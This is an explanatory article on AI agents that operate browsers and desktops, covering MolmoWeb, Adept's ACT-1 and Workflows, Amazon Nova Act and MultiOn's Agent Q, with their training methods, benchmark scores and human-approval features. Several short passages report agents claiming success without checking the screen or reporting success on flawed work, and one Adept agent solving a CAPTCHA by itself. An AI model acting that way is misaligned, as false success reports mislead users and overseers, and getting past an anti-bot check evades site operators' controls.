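# AI agents that operate software for their users: how they act, how people oversee them and how reliable they are

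## How an AI model operates software

A computer-use agent is an AI system that uses ordinary software to carry out a task the user describes in plain words. It works in a browser or on a desktop with the same controls people use, clicking buttons, typing into fields and scrolling. Some agents also run commands. In 2022 Adept, an American start-up, showed an early agent called ACT-1, which worked through a Chrome browser extension. By 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba had built models for this work, and research institutes had published open ones.

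An agent that operates software has two parts. One is an action model, which is trained to choose actions in software (click, type, run a command) as well as to produce text. The other is an ordinary program that shows the model the screen and carries out the actions it chooses. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, describes a set-up in which the model's reply specifies an action and the developer's program performs it, usually on a virtual machine. Developers can build oversight into this program by having it check an action before performing it.

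Unlike an agent, a chatbot produces only text, so it can explain how to change a delivery date, but the user has to do the clicking. A fixed automation script can click, but it follows a sequence that a programmer wrote for one version of one page, and it fails when a button moves. A program can also skip the page and send structured requests to a company's API (application programming interface). This is fast and exact, but many companies do not offer an API. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a paper on a computer-use model from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues for operating software through the screen because older systems, desktop applications and many websites often offer their functions only through a visual interface.

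### One task, step by step

Suppose a customer who is already logged in to an online shop tells an agent on Wednesday 9 December 2026, "Move my lamp delivery to next Friday." The task takes six steps.

| What the screen shows | What the agent does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's home page | Clicks "Your orders" | Little: a wrong click costs one step back |
| Two open orders, a desk lamp and a floor lamp | Clicks the desk lamp | The instruction fits both orders |
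| The order, due on 16 December | Clicks "Change delivery" | "Cancel order" is the button beside it |
| A calendar for December | Clicks 11 | "Next Friday" may mean 11 or 18 December, and 18 lies directly below 11 |
| A summary of the change | Clicks "Confirm" | The shop releases the old slot and another customer takes it |
| A page with the result | Reports to the customer and stops | The page may show an error that the agent overlooks |

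MolmoWeb, a web agent from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a convenient example of these steps because Ai2 has published its weights, training data and code. Ai2's announcement, *MolmoWeb* (2026), describes the loop as "look at the screen, decide what to do, do it". According to the technical paper, *MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026), at each step the model receives the instruction, a screenshot of the browser window, the page's address and title, and a record of its ten previous steps. This input is the observation plus some history. The model returns a short "thought" in English and one action.

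At the calendar, the thought might be that the customer means 11 December, and the action might be `mouse_click(62.50, 40.00)`. The two numbers are percentages of the window's width and height, so in a window of 1,280 by 720 pixels, the program clicks 800 pixels from the left and 288 from the top. The page changes, the program takes a new screenshot, and the loop starts again.

Agents differ slightly in how they stop. Anthropic's loop ends when the model answers with text and requests no further action, or when it reaches a limit set by the developer. *OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for desktop agents, requires the agent to declare the task done or failed before it runs out of steps. In both cases, the model normally judges whether the work is finished, and it can be wrong. Anthropic warns developers that its Claude models sometimes assume an action succeeded without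 checking, and suggests instructing them to take and evaluate a screenshot after every step. Without that check, an agent asked to change a delivery date could tell the customer that the date had been changed even though the shop had rejected it.

Seeing the screen more accurately does not resolve the two ambiguities in the example, so the agent must guess or ask. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured how much such ambiguity lowers the success rate. They rewrote the instructions of OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks, to spell out what the scoring program checks, and the success rate of an agent built on GPT-5 rose from 57.6% to 68.1%. Real users have no scoring program to consult, so they would probably gain less by wording their requests carefully.

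No one can reliably undo a click on "Confirm", so developers often require a confirmation here, in which the agent asks the user to approve a particular action before taking it. Ai2 was more cautious with MolmoWeb. It left logins and financial transactions out of the model's training, and the public demonstration blocks password and credit card fields. Ai2 lists preventing irreversible actions among the unsolved questions.

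### What the agent is given to look at

An AI model commonly observes a web page through a screenshot, the Document Object Model or the accessibility tree. The Document Object Model is the browser's internal tree of everything on the page. The accessibility tree is a smaller version that browsers build for screen readers, with a role and a name for each control, such as "button, Confirm".

Gupta and colleagues chose screenshots for MolmoWeb because screenshots work on any page that a person can use. Page structures vary between sites, change with small updates and can be incomplete when a page builds its content as it runs. A page structure such as an accessibility tree can also take up tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than a screenshot.

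A model that works from screenshots must read text from an image and do its own grounding, which means finding the exact screen element or position that an intended action refers to. With an accessibility tree, the model only gives the element's number, and the program looks up its position. In the MolmoWeb paper, an agent that used Google's Gemini 3 Flash and accessibility trees completed 85.6% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a test on popular websites, while the larger MolmoWeb model completed 78.2%. On DeepShop, a set of shopping tasks, the Gemini agent completed 55.3% and MolmoWeb 42.3%. Gemini is presumably a much bigger model, so the type of observation can explain only part of the gap.

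Occasional grounding errors can add up over several clicks. On ScreenSpot v2, which tests whether a model can point at a described element, the smaller MolmoWeb model was right 89.5% of the time. If each of the five clicks in the delivery task had that chance of landing, independently of the others, all five would land in about 57% of attempts. In practice, an agent that opens the wrong order can see the mistake and go back, so most misses delay the task but don't make it fail. A miss on the calendar is more serious if the agent confirms without first reading the summary.

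Many systems now combine screenshots with the page's text or structure. *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark on Salesforce's business software, gave its browser agents the page's text and a screenshot with the elements marked, while its desktop agents received only plain screenshots. Anthropic has since added a browser tool that reads the page's structure alongside the screenshot and acts on a specific element, according to the company's *Build production agents with computer use*.

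### What the agent can do

MolmoWeb chooses among 13 actions, which include clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing, opening a tab, waiting and sending the user a message. Anthropic's desktop tool has 17, including a zoom for small print. Most of the mouse actions use screen coordinates, so they work in any program with a screen but miss their target when the contents of the screen move. If a banner above the shop's calendar disappears after the screenshot, the calendar slides up and the click meant for the 11th lands on the 18th. The sample code in OpenAI's developer guide guards against this by checking the target's position again immediately before an approved click.

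Clicks on named elements still work when the layout changes, but they depend on the page's author having labelled the controls sensibly. Keystrokes don't need to be aimed, and Anthropic recommends keyboard shortcuts for menus and scrollbars that the model handles badly with the mouse. However, typed text goes wherever the text cursor is, so if the preceding click missed the field, the text ends up somewhere else.

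Code is the most powerful of these options. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts, which can combine several clicks with loops and conditions. In a shell, the text window where an operating system accepts commands, one line can replace a long series of clicks, for instance to rename 200 files. A shell would not help with the lamp, because the order is stored in the shop's database and the customer can reach it only through the page.

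A shell is of little use to a model that has not learned when to use it. In *HybridCUA*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave four existing agents a shell, and all four agents scored lower on OSWorld, by 2.5 to 11.5 percentage points. The researchers then trained a small model to use both the shell and the screen. It solved 53.6% of the tasks in 14.0 steps on average, while the same model with comparable training on the screen alone solved 50.4% in 22.1 steps. *Qwen-CUA* reports that, without such training, a shell cut the average number of turns on a test of personal computing tasks from 63.6 to 49.1 but also lowered the score from 58.7 to 55.1.

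Some agents also take several actions in one turn. The program runs them in order and, in Anthropic's design, stops at the first failure and reports to the model which actions it skipped. On the long office tasks of *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 needed about 103 turns per task this way, compared with 190 when it took one action per turn, and finished slightly more tasks. But in the shop, an agent that sends "click 11" and "click Confirm" together confirms without seeing the summary in between. Anthropic tells developers who want a person to approve consequential actions to check before each action in the group, because one turn can complete the whole change.

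### The formal model of a task

Researchers describe such a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step under incomplete information. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues write it as

M = ⟨S, O, A, T, I, R⟩.

S is the set of states the computer can be in, O the set of possible observations, A the set of actions and I the set of possible instructions. The transition function T takes a state and an action and returns a probability for each possible next state, since the same click can have different results on different days. The reward R is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the instruction and on everything that happened in the attempt. A task is a pair (s₀, i), where s₀ is the starting state, here the shop with two open orders, and i is an instruction from I.

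The words "partially observable" carry most of the difficulty. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, splits the state at step t into two parts, sₜ = (hₜ, oₜ), where oₜ is what the agent observes and hₜ is hidden from it. In the shop, the hidden part includes whether the slot on 11 December is still free, and any notice further down the page. Two states can also look identical and call for different actions. If the summary page shows a date but no product, the agent cannot tell from the page which lamp it is about to move. It has to rely on what came before, so its rule for choosing an action, π, takes the whole history into account:

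π(aₜ | o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ).

A trajectory is the full record of observations and actions in one attempt. Few agents keep all of it in the model's input, because screenshots take a lot of computation to process. MolmoWeb sees only the current screenshot, so it retains a fact from an earlier page only if it wrote that fact into a thought. Gupta and colleagues found that it does this sometimes but not reliably. Qwen-CUA keeps up to 20 screenshots. Beyond that, it replaces the oldest ten with a placeholder but keeps the reasoning and actions that went with them.

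### How the models learn and how benchmarks score them

Training usually begins with demonstrations. The model sees an instruction and the history up to some step, and learns to predict the next action. MolmoWeb's data contain 36,000 tasks that crowdworkers carried out on real websites, a larger number of trajectories produced by other AI agents, and over seven million grounding examples, each pairing a description of an element with the point to click. Gupta and colleagues trained one model on 2,700 human trajectories and another on 2,700 AI trajectories for the same instructions. The model trained on AI trajectories scored 53.0% on WebVoyager, and the one trained on human trajectories scored 35.4%. They attribute the gap to people exploring and taking detours on unfamiliar sites, while the agents, which worked from accessibility trees, took more direct routes.

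MolmoWeb's training stops there. Many other models go on to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in practice environments, such as imitation web shops, and a program inspects the result and assigns a reward. Training then makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely. The Qwen team built about 40,000 such tasks. It ran eight trial attempts at each task before training on it and kept the task only if some attempts succeeded and some failed, since the model learns nothing from a task it always or never completes. Agent Q, which the start-up MultiOn presented in 2024, added a search through alternative actions. In the screen-only version of the model from Chen and colleagues, demonstrations raised the OSWorld score from 38.8% to 44.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 50.4%. A reward based on the final result cannot penalise damage that the checking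 program does not look for.

Benchmarks score attempts in much the same way, by inspecting the state in which the agent leaves the computer. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which the agent met every requirement. The partial score is the average share of a task's checkpoints that it met, whether or not it finished. If sᵢ is the score of task i, from 0 to 1, and there are N tasks, then *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper that tests a self-improving agent on OSWorld 2.0, computes them as

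partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

binary completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N.

The task of changing the lamp's delivery date could have four equally weighted checkpoints: the agent changed the right order, chose 11 December, left the address alone and left the other order alone. An agent that chose 18 December but met the other three would get a partial score of 0.75 and a binary completion score of 0. For a customer who is at home only on the 11th, the binary score is the better measure. The two scores can differ widely, as they did on *OSWorld 2.0*, where Claude Opus 4.8 reached a partial score of 54.8% and a binary completion of 20.6%.

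On live websites the tester cannot check the shop's database, so a second AI model usually judges success from the screenshots and the agent's final answer. MolmoWeb's 78.2% on WebVoyager was judged this way and is an average over single attempts. With four attempts per task the figure rises to 94.7%, but this is pass@4, the chance that at least one of the four succeeds. It is weak evidence about pass^4, the chance that all four succeed. In the lamp example, pass@4 would count three deliveries on the wrong day and one on the right day as a success.

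## Adept and Amazon Nova Act: from open commands to scripted workflows

Adept set out to build a system that could do anything a person can do on a computer, and in September 2022 it presented ACT-1 as the first step. In December 2025 Amazon released Nova Act for general use, after developing it in a lab built around former Adept staff. Nova Act automates repetitive browser tasks and performs best when a developer has divided them into short commands. Over those three years, the people behind both products gave up much of the original generality to make their agents more reliable.

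### The open command

ACT-1 was a large Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and it worked through a Chrome browser extension. According to Adept's *ACT-1* (2022), the model received a custom "rendering" of the visible part of the page, which Adept designed to work across websites. It could click, type and scroll, and it chose its targets from the elements on the page. The user typed a request into a text box, and the model carried it out. In one video, a single sentence replaced ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a program for managing sales. Other videos showed the model working in a spreadsheet, moving between programs and looking up facts online.

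The user's job was to correct the model. Adept called ACT-1 "highly coachable" and said that it could fix a mistake after one piece of human feedback. The company did not explain whether a correction changed the model permanently or only for the current task, and it did not describe the training data. That data may not have included recordings of people doing tasks, an obvious source, since Adept still listed learning from demonstrations as future research in November 2023.

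Adept published no error rates for ACT-1. It promised a technical article, but its list of blog posts contains no later post about the model. The videos, which the company sped up, show that ACT-1 could complete such tasks at least once, but not how often it failed.

### Workflows that a user could watch

In November 2023 Adept opened a public experiment called Workflows. It had the more modest aim of an agent that could quickly learn a tedious task from a user and then run it reliably. Adept (2023) explained that the most valuable tasks are specific to a job or a company, and that even adding a sales lead to a customer database works differently from firm to firm. In one example, an accounting manager has the agent open invoices attached to emails and copy their numbers and totals into the payment software.

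Workflows ran on a new model, ACT-2, which worked from screen pixels and acted through coordinates and keystrokes. It could therefore operate pages such as Bing Maps, which draws its map as a single image with no elements to select. But the user had to do more of the planning, because a workflow was a series of actions such as "click" and "type". Adept expected to accept higher-level instructions later.

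Users ran a workflow one action at a time while building or testing it. Afterwards the agent could run all the actions automatically, showing each step and asking the user for any information it needed. Adept said it had designed the product for human supervision because it shared the concerns about fully autonomous agents, but it did not describe any automatic stop before a consequential click. In the lamp example, a customer watching an automatic run would have had to spot the wrong date before the agent clicked "Confirm".

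Adept reported more than 95% reliability for the enterprise customers it worked with directly to get their workflows running. Other users had to word their prompts carefully, and some sites worked better than others.

### Fixed calls and plain English

Users could also write workflows as code. The Adept Workflow Language is a subset of JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Adept's *Tips for the Advanced Editor* describes how a workflow can ask the model a question about the screen, store the answer and use it in an ordinary "if" statement. In August 2024 Adept presented the language as the basis of its enterprise product. A workflow for the lamp delivery might look like this:

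```
goToURL(ordersPage);
click("Desk lamp");
click("Change delivery");
act("Choose Friday 11 December and stop at the summary");
let date = answerQuestionAboutScreen("What is the new delivery date?");
if (date == "11 December") {
  click("Confirm");
}
```

The first line opens a known address, so the model has nothing to decide. For `click`, the model only does the grounding, which means it returns the coordinates of a box around the label, according to the website 4o4-ai's summary of Adept's August post. The `act` line gives the agent an instruction in plain English. The agent then plans the steps, issues the same kinds of commands itself and assesses the screen after each one.

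The last lines are a check in ordinary code. If the model returns "Fri, 11 Dec", the comparison fails and the workflow ends without confirming, which is inconvenient but harmless. If the model misreads 18 as 11, the check passes and the workflow confirms the wrong date.

Adept's post showed three versions of one workflow: one made only of fixed calls, one that mixed fixed calls with English, and one entirely in English. Fixed calls keep the agent "on rails", while English instructions let it adapt when a page changes. Even a fairly prescriptive workflow keeps some of that flexibility. Adept adapted one that created a sales lead in HubSpot to work in Salesforce in under five minutes, by changing the address and a few field names. The company gave no error rates for the three versions, so readers could not tell how much each fixed call improved reliability.

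### From Adept to Amazon

By August 2024 most of Adept's staff had left. On 28 June the company announced that David Luan, its co-founder and chief executive, was joining Amazon. Four other co-founders went too, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024). Amazon also licensed Adept's agent technology. Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024) reported that the start-up had raised more than $410 million. Adept had around 100 employees before the deal, and GeekWire reported that about 20 would stay, with the head of engineering, Zach Brock, as chief executive.

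Adept gave money as the reason. In a statement quoted in AWSInsider's *Amazon Snags Adept Execs* (2024), the company said that pursuing both general intelligence and an enterprise product would have meant raising a lot of money for its foundation models, the large general models that products are built on. It chose to focus on agents, using its existing models.

Luan went on to lead Amazon's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Lab in San Francisco, which the company established in December 2024. The lab's first release was a research preview of Nova Act, in March 2025.

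### Small commands joined by code

In that first announcement, Amazon wrote that agents given high-level goals "still require constant human hovering and supervision", and that the best models completed only 30% to 60% of whole tasks on many web benchmarks. To address this, Amazon has developers divide a workflow into small commands, such as searching or checking out, and join them with Python code. Developers can add detail where the agent tends to go wrong, such as an instruction to refuse the insurance offer at checkout. For sensitive steps such as entering a password, the code can control the browser directly, without the model.

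Amazon's *Nova Act SDK*, the guide to its software development kit, uses a trip to show how to divide a task into smaller commands. It discourages using one long prompt that asks the agent to book the hotel with the highest star rating under $100, then find a rental car, then reserve lunch nearby. In the version with the most commands, the first searches for hotels in Houston on given dates and the second sorts them by average customer review. The third books the first hotel at $100 or less and returns its address, which the Python code inserts into the commands for the restaurant and the car.

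Dividing the task has changed it slightly. A hotel's star rating differs from its average customer review, so the two versions could book different hotels. The open prompt left the agent to work out how to find the best hotel, whereas the developer of the divided version has decided this for every run.

This differs from Adept's vision for ACT-1, in which anyone who could put an idea into words could carry it out. Amazon offers a web page for trying Nova Act without code, but for repeatable results it advises splitting the task into stages and connecting them in code. A company that reschedules a thousand deliveries a week might write a Python program for this, but a customer rescheduling one lamp delivery would not.

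Amazon also trained the preview's successor differently. In March 2025 it argued that agents need reinforcement learning in many practice environments because simple demonstrations are not enough. The successor, from December 2025, uses a customised version of Amazon's Nova 2 Lite model. Amazon's *Building AI agents that actually work* describes training the model by trial and error in imitations of customer databases, travel sites and project management tools. Amazon trained the model together with the software that drives the browser, and credits this for much of the agent's reliability.

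### The arithmetic of many steps

A simple calculation shows why long tasks are hard. Let p be the chance that the agent gets one step right and n the number of steps. If every step must succeed, and the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance of completing the task is

P = pⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, the completion rate falls to about 36%. Completing 90% of ten-step tasks requires about 98.95% reliability per step. Amazon has found that Nova Act works most reliably on tasks of fewer than 30 steps, and completing 90% of 30-step tasks would require about 99.65% per step.

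In Amazon's own tests in March 2025, Nova Act handled 93.9% of text elements and 87.9% of icons correctly on the web part of the ScreenSpot grounding test. It beat the Anthropic and OpenAI models that Amazon tested alongside it on both measures. On a second grounding test, GroundUI Web, Nova Act scored 80.5%, slightly below those models.

Dividing a task into shorter commands does not by itself make it more likely to succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, five commands of four steps each all succeed with probability (p⁴)⁵, which is the same as p²⁰ for one command of 20 steps. But code can carry out some steps exactly, check the result of each command and repeat the ones that failed. A narrow, complete instruction also leaves less room for misreading, which should raise p.

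Checking each command and retrying it if it fails can make a task much more likely to succeed. If p is 95%, a four-step command succeeds about 81% of the time. If the code catches every failure and retries the command once, the command succeeds about 97% of the time, and all five commands succeed about 84% of the time. With no checks along the way, retrying the whole 20-step task once would bring its success rate to only about 59%.

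However, this assumes that the check never misses an error, the second try is as likely to work as the first, and a failed try changes nothing. The last assumption often fails in practice. If the agent books a hotel room but the code does not recognise the confirmation page, a second try books another room.

The formula also ignores agents that correct themselves. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, its effective success rate per step is

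p + (1 − p) × r.

If an agent gets 95% of steps right (p) and recovers from 80% of its errors (r), its effective success rate per step is 99%, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Amazon uses reinforcement learning partly to teach Nova Act to recover when a task goes off course, so pⁿ probably underestimates its success rate over n steps. An agent can't recover from a click that no one can undo, so r is zero for that step.

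Steps are also not independent. For example, an agent might make no errors on nine websites out of ten and get half its steps wrong on the tenth. It would average 95% per step but complete about 90% of 20-step tasks, because all its errors fall on one site. Adept's remark that some sites worked better than others suggests that real errors cluster in this way. If so, an average over many sites is a poor guide to how an agent will perform on a customer's own. A company can also raise its success rate without improving the model, by choosing which sites to support.

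### When the agent hands over to a person

With Nova Act, Amazon moved much of the supervision away from the run. Adept had made every step visible to the user, although in one of its examples a recruiter did other work while the agent ran in a background tab. Amazon told developers that they no longer need to watch every action once a workflow works, and showed an agent that orders a salad for delivery every Tuesday unattended. People now write and test the workflow beforehand, and step in when the agent stops and escalates a case it cannot settle.

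AWS's *Amazon Nova Act User Guide* (2026), from Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, covers two forms of human involvement. The first is approval: the agent sends a screenshot to a reviewer, who picks an answer such as "approve" or "reject", possibly some time later. The second is takeover, in which a person operates the browser through a live video connection. Amazon's example for takeover is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated visitors out. (In one of Adept's workflows of 2024, the agent solved the CAPTCHA itself because the instructions told it to.)

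Neither form works unless a developer has set it up. Amazon's SDK guide describes both as functions for developers to implement. The *User Guide* recommends a managed service for human intervention, with custom code as the alternative. Amazon also asks people not to touch the browser while a command is running, because the model will not detect what they have changed. So a supervisor who sees a mistake coming should stop the agent before correcting the page.

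AWS leaves customers to decide where a person must approve an agent's actions. *Amazon Nova Act* (2025), AWS's document on the service's intended uses and limits, recommends human validation at suitable points in sensitive work such as financial transactions. OpenAI instead built confirmation before purchases into its agents.

The same document gives a healthcare example in which an agent fills in employees' applications for health benefits using data from PDF files. The agent escalates applications with missing information to the personnel department for review. AWS rates the impact of an incorrect submission as high and that of a delay as medium. Escalation mainly prevents incorrect submissions when the agent can detect the problem, such as a date of birth field left empty. If the agent copies the date from the wrong employee's file, the field looks normal and the application may never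 reach a reviewer.

### What the 90% and 95% figures measure

When Nova Act became generally available in December 2025, the lab wrote that customers were "achieving 90% reliability" on browser workflows. AWS's *Build reliable AI agents for UI workflow automation with Amazon Nova Act* promised "over 90% task reliability at scale". These two figures are similar to the two earlier ones, but all four measure different things.

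| Claim | Whose tasks | Runs and judge | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adept, November 2023: over 95% | Workflows of enterprise customers | Not stated | Adept helped to set up the workflows, and users could watch each step |
| Amazon, March 2025: over 90% | Amazon's internal tests of single skills, such as picking a date | Not stated | Developers had to combine the skills into workflows |
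| Amazon, December 2025: 90% | Customers' workflows, such as updating a customer record | Not stated | Customers designed the workflows; the number of escalated cases is not stated |
| AWS, December 2025: over 90% | Not stated | Not stated | Supervisors could step in; how often is not stated |

The March 2025 figure is the easiest to misread because it refers to individual skills, not whole tasks. A booking form with two date pickers, a drop-down menu and a pop-up window requires using such skills four times. At 90% each, an agent that could not recover from errors would complete the form about 66% of the time. The December 2025 figures refer to whole workflows, so they are considerably stronger claims, but a workflow can be as short as updating one record.

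AWS comes closest to a definition in its document on intended uses. A workflow succeeds if the agent completes it as specified, it contains no errors that require manual intervention, and it meets standards of safety, fairness and reliability. AWS adds that evaluation scores are averages over several runs, typically five, but does not connect either statement to the 90%. An average also cannot show whether the agent always fails the same 10% of tasks or fails each task in 10% of runs.

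It is also unclear how escalations count. Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 benefit applications correctly. It might have passed the other ten to the personnel department, or submitted them with mistakes and reported success. Either way the agent is "90% reliable", but in the first case the department would have an afternoon's work to do, and in the second ten employees could end up with the wrong insurance.

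Amazon's customer stories have the same gap. The start-up Sola uses Nova Act in processes that run hundreds of thousands of times a month, and its chief executive, Jessica Wu, said errors aren't acceptable in them. At a 90% success rate, every 100,000 runs would produce 10,000 failures. Sola's rate must be much higher, or something else must catch the failures, but Amazon does not give the rate. The car rental company Hertz uses the agent to test its booking site, and Amazon Leo, Amazon's satellite internet business, uses it to test its website and apps. Failures matter less in testing, because a failed run takes up some of an engineer's time but does not affect a customer's reservation.

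AWS tells customers to measure reliability themselves, because they know best what counts as success. This is reasonable advice, but a precise measurement takes more runs than one might expect. If an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, its measured success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 99%. With 90 successes in 100 runs, the interval is still roughly 82% to 95%.

### Nova Act in 2026, and the same trade elsewhere

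Luan announced his departure from Amazon in February 2026, and GeekWire found that four of the five Adept co-founders who had joined the company had left by then. Amazon later closed the San Francisco site that had produced Nova Act, but GeekWire reported that the service remained available and customers continued to use it. At the end of July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that Amazon was phasing out most of the Nova family to concentrate on one new flagship model. Nova Act's model belongs to that family, so the service may eventually need a different one. AWS has meanwhile offered a preview of a newer version, 1.1. Its 2026 guide lists "high reliability" first among the benefits but gives no figure for it.

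Other companies have reached similar designs. Salesforce's Agent Script language combines fixed logic with a language model because, as Shrivastava (2026) explains in *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals*, a developer can instruct a model to verify a customer before sharing order details but cannot guarantee that it will do so every time. Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that clicks and keystrokes are brittle, inefficient and difficult to verify, and that web agents should instead use typed actions, which are defined operations with specified inputs.

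General agents have improved considerably since Amazon's admission in March 2025, which weakens the case for scripting short tasks. Even MolmoWeb completes most WebVoyager tasks from a plain instruction. But Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed only about a fifth of the long office tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, so dividing up long tasks still looks worthwhile.

A scripted task can also run on many websites. The password manager 1Password used a single Nova Act prompt to log in to hundreds of different sites, which a conventional script could hardly do. The agent works across sites but only logs in. That is a good tradeoff for a business that repeats one job on many sites, but it does little for someone with a different errand every day, the user Adept had in mind in 2022.

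A newer approach has the agent write the script. In *Webwright*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, the model explores a website by writing code, producing a program that can repeat the task. Amazon Leo does something similar in its tests with Nova Act. The agent carries out a test once, then the system replays the recorded actions exactly, three times faster and with no further AI costs, and adapts when the page changes. Replaying removes the variation between runs but repeats any mistake the agent made in the first one, so it helps for a person to check that run before relying on the rest.

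## MultiOn's Agent Q: learning to make bookings by search and feedback

MultiOn, a start-up founded by Omar Shaya and Div Garg, built an agent for people with a different errand every day, the kind of user Adept first had in mind. Krishnan (2024) reports that MultiOn released a browser extension to a limited group in January 2023, and that by November more than 30,000 people were waiting for the next launch. Cerebral Valley's *CV Deep Dive* reports that videos of the agent booking flights, ordering food and reserving tables went viral late that year.

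In August 2024 MultiOn presented Agent Q, a method for training an agent by having it try different actions on a website and compare the results. In tests limited to one kind of task on one website, the restaurant booking site OpenTable, the method raised an open model's success rate from 18.6% to 81.7%, and to 95.4% when the agent could also search during the task.

### What the user could see and stop

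The extension worked in the user's own Chrome browser, already logged in to their email, shops and social media. In January 2024 Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, asked the agent to look up AI news and post a few tweets from his account. He did not ask in his prompt to see the text first. In the podcast's *The Quest for Autonomous Web Agents with Div Garg*, Labenz said that the task broadly worked, that the tweet was below his usual standards, and that none of the 5,000 people it reached questioned where it came from.

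MultiOn later concentrated on developers, who could run the agent in a user's browser or in one hosted by the company. MultiOn's *Documentation* describes two modes. In the automatic mode, the agent continued until it finished or needed more information. In the other, it returned a status after each step (continue, ask the user, or done) and, on request, a screenshot. The developer's program could then add an instruction or close the session. Users could also write "skills", plain-language rules for particular websites, as guardrails for sensitive tasks.

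The agent used the "ask the user" status to request information, such as which of two restaurants the user meant. A developer could add a confirmation before purchases in the step-by-step mode, but the program would have had to recognise which step was the purchase.

### Searching over web pages

An agent that learns only from the final result of a booking struggles to work out which step to change. If it makes 14 choices and books a table for the wrong day, 13 of them may have been fine. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The agent makes several attempts that branch off at different pages and records how often each branch leads to success.

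Each node in the tree is a page together with the history that led to it, and each branch is an action. The agent reads a simplified version of the page's HTML with the interactive elements marked. It then writes brief reasoning and a command, such as to click, type text or ask the user for help.

At a new page, the model proposes K different actions. The website gives no reward until the end of the task, so the same model then acts as a critic and ranks its proposals. It picks the most useful one, the program removes that action from the list, and the model picks again until it has ranked them all.

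To choose which branch to follow, the program uses a rule called UCB1, which selects the action with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c × √( ln N(h) / (1 + N(h′)) ).

Here h is the current node and a is a possible action. Q(h, a) is the average result of past attempts that took this action, starting at 0. N(h) is the number of visits to the current node, and N(h′) is the number of visits to the node that the action leads to. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The first term favours actions that have worked, and the second favours actions the agent has rarely tried.

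After following the tree to a node it has not yet explored, the agent carries on from there with its usual choices until the attempt ends. This is the rollout. The result R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the program passes it back up the path, updating every action that the attempt took within the tree:

Q(h, a) ← (Q(h, a) × N(h, a) + R) / (N(h, a) + 1)

N(h, a) ← N(h, a) + 1,

where N(h, a) counts the attempts that took action a at node h. The first line is just a running average.

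### One booking as a small tree

Suppose a user wants a table for two at a restaurant called Lucia in Boston, on Friday 11 December at 19:00. The browser's location is New York, and the results page lists a Lucia in each city. The model proposes three actions and ranks them: open the Boston restaurant, change the city to Boston, open the New York restaurant. The numbers below are invented, and c is 1.5.

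| Action on the results page | Successes after five attempts | Q | UCB1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Lucia, Boston | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 1.62 |
| Change the city | 0 of 1 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Open Lucia, New York | 0 of 1 | 0 | 1.35 |

The Boston restaurant has the highest score, so the agent opens it on the sixth attempt. It clicks a 19:00 slot without changing the date and books a table for the wrong day, so R is 0 and the restaurant's average falls to (0.67 × 3 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. The restaurant's UCB1 score falls to 1.40, while the scores of the other two actions rise to 1.42 because the agent has visited the page again. If the ranking breaks the tie, the agent changes the city on the seventh attempt. It succeeds, which raises that action's average from 0 to 0.5.

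Opening the Boston restaurant did not cause the sixth attempt to fail. The search can reveal this because it keeps a separate average for each action on the next page, where opening the date picker might average 0.5 and clicking the 19:00 slot straight away might average 0. The agent can learn much more about its mistake from comparing those two actions than from the fact that the booking failed.

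### From branches to training pairs

With only a few attempts per branch, these averages are unreliable. Putta and colleagues therefore combined them with the critic's ranking:

Q(h, a) = α × Q_search(h, a) + (1 − α) × Q_rank(h, a).

Q_search is the average from the attempts, Q_rank is a value based on the action's place in the ranking, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of each. When the values of two actions at the same node differ by more than a chosen threshold, the actions become a preference pair, with the better one as the winner.

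In the example, suppose first, second and third place in the ranking are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and α is 0.5. The Boston restaurant then gets 0.75, changing the city 0.5 and the New York restaurant 0. With a threshold of 0.3, the first two actions each form a pair with the third, but not with each other. However, a bad ranking can cancel out the results of the search. If the model had ranked New York first and Boston second, both would get a combined value of 0.5 and the program would not pair them, even though choosing the New York restaurant had never worked.

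The pairs are the training data for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model directly from comparisons, without first training a separate model to predict rewards. For pairs of actions, training minimises

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(a_w | h) / π_ref(a_w | h) ) − β log( π_θ(a_l | h) / π_ref(a_l | h) ) ) ].

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and E for the average over all the pairs.
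- a_w is the winning action, a_l the losing one, and h the history up to that point.
- π_θ(a | h) is the probability that the model in training gives to action a, and π_ref(a | h) the probability that a fixed reference version gave it.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β sets how strongly changes relative to the reference count.

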